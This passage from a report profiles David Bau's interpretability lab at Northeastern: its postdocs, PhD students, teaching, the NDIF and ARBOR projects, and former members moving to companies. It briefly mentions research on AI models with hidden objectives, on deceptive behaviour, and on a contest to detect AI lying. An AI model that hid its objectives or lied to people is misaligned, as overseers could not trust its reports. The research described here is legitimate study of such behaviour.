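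The team's methods have broadened to include black-box techniques, such as better ways to question a model about its motives. Marks's posts include a test of sparse autoencoders on board-game models in August 2024 and the audit of a model with a hidden objective in March 2025. Later that March he posted *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress*, a title that nearly summarizes Nanda's position.

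Mueller came from Johns Hopkins, where he wrote a dissertation on how language models acquire syntax. He held a fellowship to work with Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, and was first author of the lab's survey of causal methods and of the MIB benchmark. He now runs his own research at Boston University on understanding and controlling language models. In a talk announced for UMass Amherst's *Machine Learning and Friends Lunch*, he argued that interpretability must capture how models change over time as well as what they represent. This would extend the lab's approach, because causal tracing maps a finished model on a fixed sentence. He also co-wrote the study that trained a model with little practice at copying, which is one step in that direction.

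Wendler's projects at the lab included sparse autoencoders for image generators, the search for topics a model refuses to discuss, and the two-week test of agents. He now trains world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. His website has a small transformer that generates the video game Pong frame by frame. He still lists interpretability as a research interest, but he describes his job as building models, so it's unclear how much of the lab's work he uses there.

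People have also joined the lab from elsewhere. Gabriele Sarti joined in 2026 to work on NDIF, after similar research with a Dutch consortium through the University of Groningen, according to his profile from Khoury College, Northeastern's computer science school. He had previously held a research role at Amazon Web Services. Wang had already co-written four papers with Bau as a student of Jun-Yan Zhu, Bau's collaborator on *GAN Dissection*.

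### The eleven PhD students

None of the eleven is recorded as having graduated. That isn't surprising, because the first students arrived in 2022 and an American PhD in computer science usually takes at least five years. Khoury College's *Arnab Sen Sharma*, *Koyena Pal* and *Rohit Gandikota* profiles listed all three as PhD students in May 2026, and *Koyena Pal Resume* gives May 2027 as the date of Pal's doctorate. Bau's list of students gives only names for six of the others, so the table shows their latest joint work, if any. A joint paper shows recent collaboration, but it is weaker evidence of enrollment than a statement that someone is still a student.

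| PhD student | Work with Bau | Latest evidence of status |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Todd | Function vectors, in-context algebra | Enrolled in April 2025; joint paper at ICLR 2026 |
| Nikhil Prakash | Entity tracking, lookbacks | Enrolled in April 2026 |
| Arnab Sen Sharma | MEMIT, editing Mamba, filter heads | Enrolled in May 2026 |
| Koyena Pal | Predicting later tokens from one hidden state | Enrolled in May 2026, finishing in 2027 |
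| Rohit Gandikota | Erasing concepts, Concept Sliders | Enrolled in May 2026 |
| David Atkinson | Editing Mamba, introspection | Joint paper at COLM 2026 |
| Sheridan Feucht | Two routes for copying text | Joint paper accepted for EMNLP 2026 |
| Alex Loftus | NNsight and NDIF | Joint report in 2026 |
| Kevin Lu | Concept erasure, protein-folding models | Joint preprint in 2026 |
| Andy Arditi | No joint paper listed | On Bau's list of students |
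| Grace Proebsting | No joint paper listed | On Bau's list of students |

Students can take the lab's methods into a company without leaving the university. Prakash spent the summer of 2025 as an intern at Apple, working on how language models do mathematics. The paper that followed, *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, is about improving a model's mathematical reasoning by updating selected parts of its network. A year earlier, his entity-tracking study at the lab had found that fine-tuning on arithmetic strengthened a mechanism the model already had. The Apple project looks like an attempt to strengthen such mechanisms deliberately.

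He also brought ideas into the lab from his internships. In 2024 he worked in a research group with Atticus Geiger, who later co-authored the lookback paper.

Gandikota faced a different pressure as a PhD student. When he gave a talk at the lab in April (Gandikota, 2026), his adviser said in the introduction that the field had advanced faster than they had expected when Gandikota started. The adviser said that computer vision sometimes feels close to solved, and that anyone can now buy products for $20 a month that solve problems that had been open for years.

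Gandikota answered that companies have solved realism in generated images but not control. Someone who dislikes a word in a model's email can delete it, but someone who wanted an electric guitar in a picture and got a bass has no similar fix, because nobody can read the decision that produced the bass or change it by hand. He concluded that interpretability matters more for images than for text. That is debatable, since readable text can also hide how a model reached it, but making pictures more realistic won't solve the problem of control he identified.

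### Master's students and undergraduates

Two of the master's students have led major papers. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman wrote his thesis on image generators and was then first author of the paper that introduced NNsight and NDIF. Kerem Şahin finished his thesis, *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, in spring 2026 and is first author of the EMNLP paper on the same subject.

Bau doesn't say where the master's students and undergraduates were enrolled, and some worked with him before the Northeastern lab existed. Mahi Elango wrote her thesis on rewriting a classifier, also the subject of a paper she co-wrote in 2021, when Bau was finishing his PhD at MIT. The undergraduates William Peebles and Steven Liu co-wrote papers about image generators in 2019 and 2020. Giordano Rogers worked with Bau after the lab began and co-wrote the filter-heads paper.

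Kevin Meng, the first author of the ROME paper, was one of the earlier MIT undergraduates. He also co-wrote the MEMIT paper and the study of linear relations. Bau lists no later position for him. The Northeastern lab's reputation rests partly on Meng's work, but counting him among its former students would credit the lab with training he received elsewhere.

Some regular collaborators don't fit any of these groups. Can Rager and Jannik Brinkmann each co-wrote several of the lab's papers, but neither is on Bau's lists of students and postdocs, and he doesn't keep a separate list of visitors. Bau also served on the PhD committees of twelve students who had other advisers and so don't count as the lab's own.

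### Training people outside the lab

The lab also teaches people it doesn't employ or supervise. It usually holds a seminar on Friday mornings, and outsiders can ask to attend through a form on its website. Bau also gave keynotes at a larger gathering, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI), in August 2024 and 2025. The 2025 workshop was at Northeastern on 22 August, the date Pal announced. Bau's pages don't list attendance for either year.

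Bau's teaching materials go back to *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, a short course he organised at MIT in 2020 with Belinkov, Julius Adebayo and others. It taught students how to study a network after training, whereas most introductory courses explain how to train one. Each topic had exercises in notebooks, which combine text with code that students can run in a browser. Bau still links to the course from his website. In 2026 he taught a course called Neural Mechanics, with Prakash as a teaching assistant. He also advertises engineering fellowships at NDIF but doesn't say how many people have held one.

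ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research) is an attempt to change how researchers divide up the work. Participants use NDIF's tools to study reasoning models, and anyone can join through public discussion boards on GitHub. Northeastern Global News's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models* reported soon after the launch that more than 30 people had been involved. Early discussions covered deceptive behaviour and how a model checks its own steps or backtracks.

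Bau's reason for the project is that when a new model comes out, several labs work on the same basic questions and publish similar papers. He calls this duplication costly and slow. He wants groups to do the foundational work together in public, though he doesn't expect every project to be open. The discussions are meant to become published research, so the number of participants is only an early measure of success.

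Some duplication is useful, though. Todd's team and Hendel's team independently found similar task representations using different models and methods, which makes the finding more credible than one joint paper would. Teams that share code and assumptions from the start may also share mistakes. ARBOR would save the most effort on tasks such as preparing data and tools, where independent repetition adds little.

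In 2026, NDIF and Cadenza Labs started Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies by AI models. It had a public leaderboard by August. To rank entries, the organisers need examples where they know whether the model lied, and a detector that wins on these prepared examples might still fail on a model that deceives people unprompted. Marks's team at Anthropic also works on lie detection, so the contest lets outsiders work on a problem that a company is studying with much better access to its own models.

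### What the moves mean for independent research

Two of the three postdocs who left went to companies, but three departures are weak evidence of a trend. The lab has more PhD students, and most of them will probably choose their first jobs in 2027 or later.

Marks's move illustrates both effects. At Anthropic he can study a frontier model's internals, which Bau's students can't do for any closed model. Some of that work reaches outsiders. After Anthropic published its hidden-objective experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues built an open-weight copy that anyone can examine. But Marks could have audited Anthropic independently, and now he works there, and the company decides which of its models and results other people see. Bau's argument for access depends on many investigators who don't work for the developer.

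Marks was a mathematician before his postdoc and might never have entered the field without the lab, so it would be too simple to count his move as one researcher lost. The lab's effect on independent research depends on how many people it brings in and trains, as well as on how many leave for companies. Mueller's post strengthens independent research because, as a professor, he can train his own students.

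Joint papers have continued to appear after people left the lab. Mueller and Wendler both co-wrote the EMNLP paper on copying and a 2026 preprint on protein-folding models. Papers often come out long after the work is done, so these don't show how closely either of them still works with the lab.

The lab's ideas also reach companies without anyone changing jobs. In April 2025, Bau gave a talk called *A Third Way for AI* to Anthropic's interpretability team and also spoke at Transluce. A year earlier, he had spoken about open standards at the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anyone can read the lab's papers and use NNsight, so its methods would probably have spread to companies even if all three postdocs had stayed in universities. A company that hires one of them gains that person's time and judgment, which are harder for a university lab to replace.
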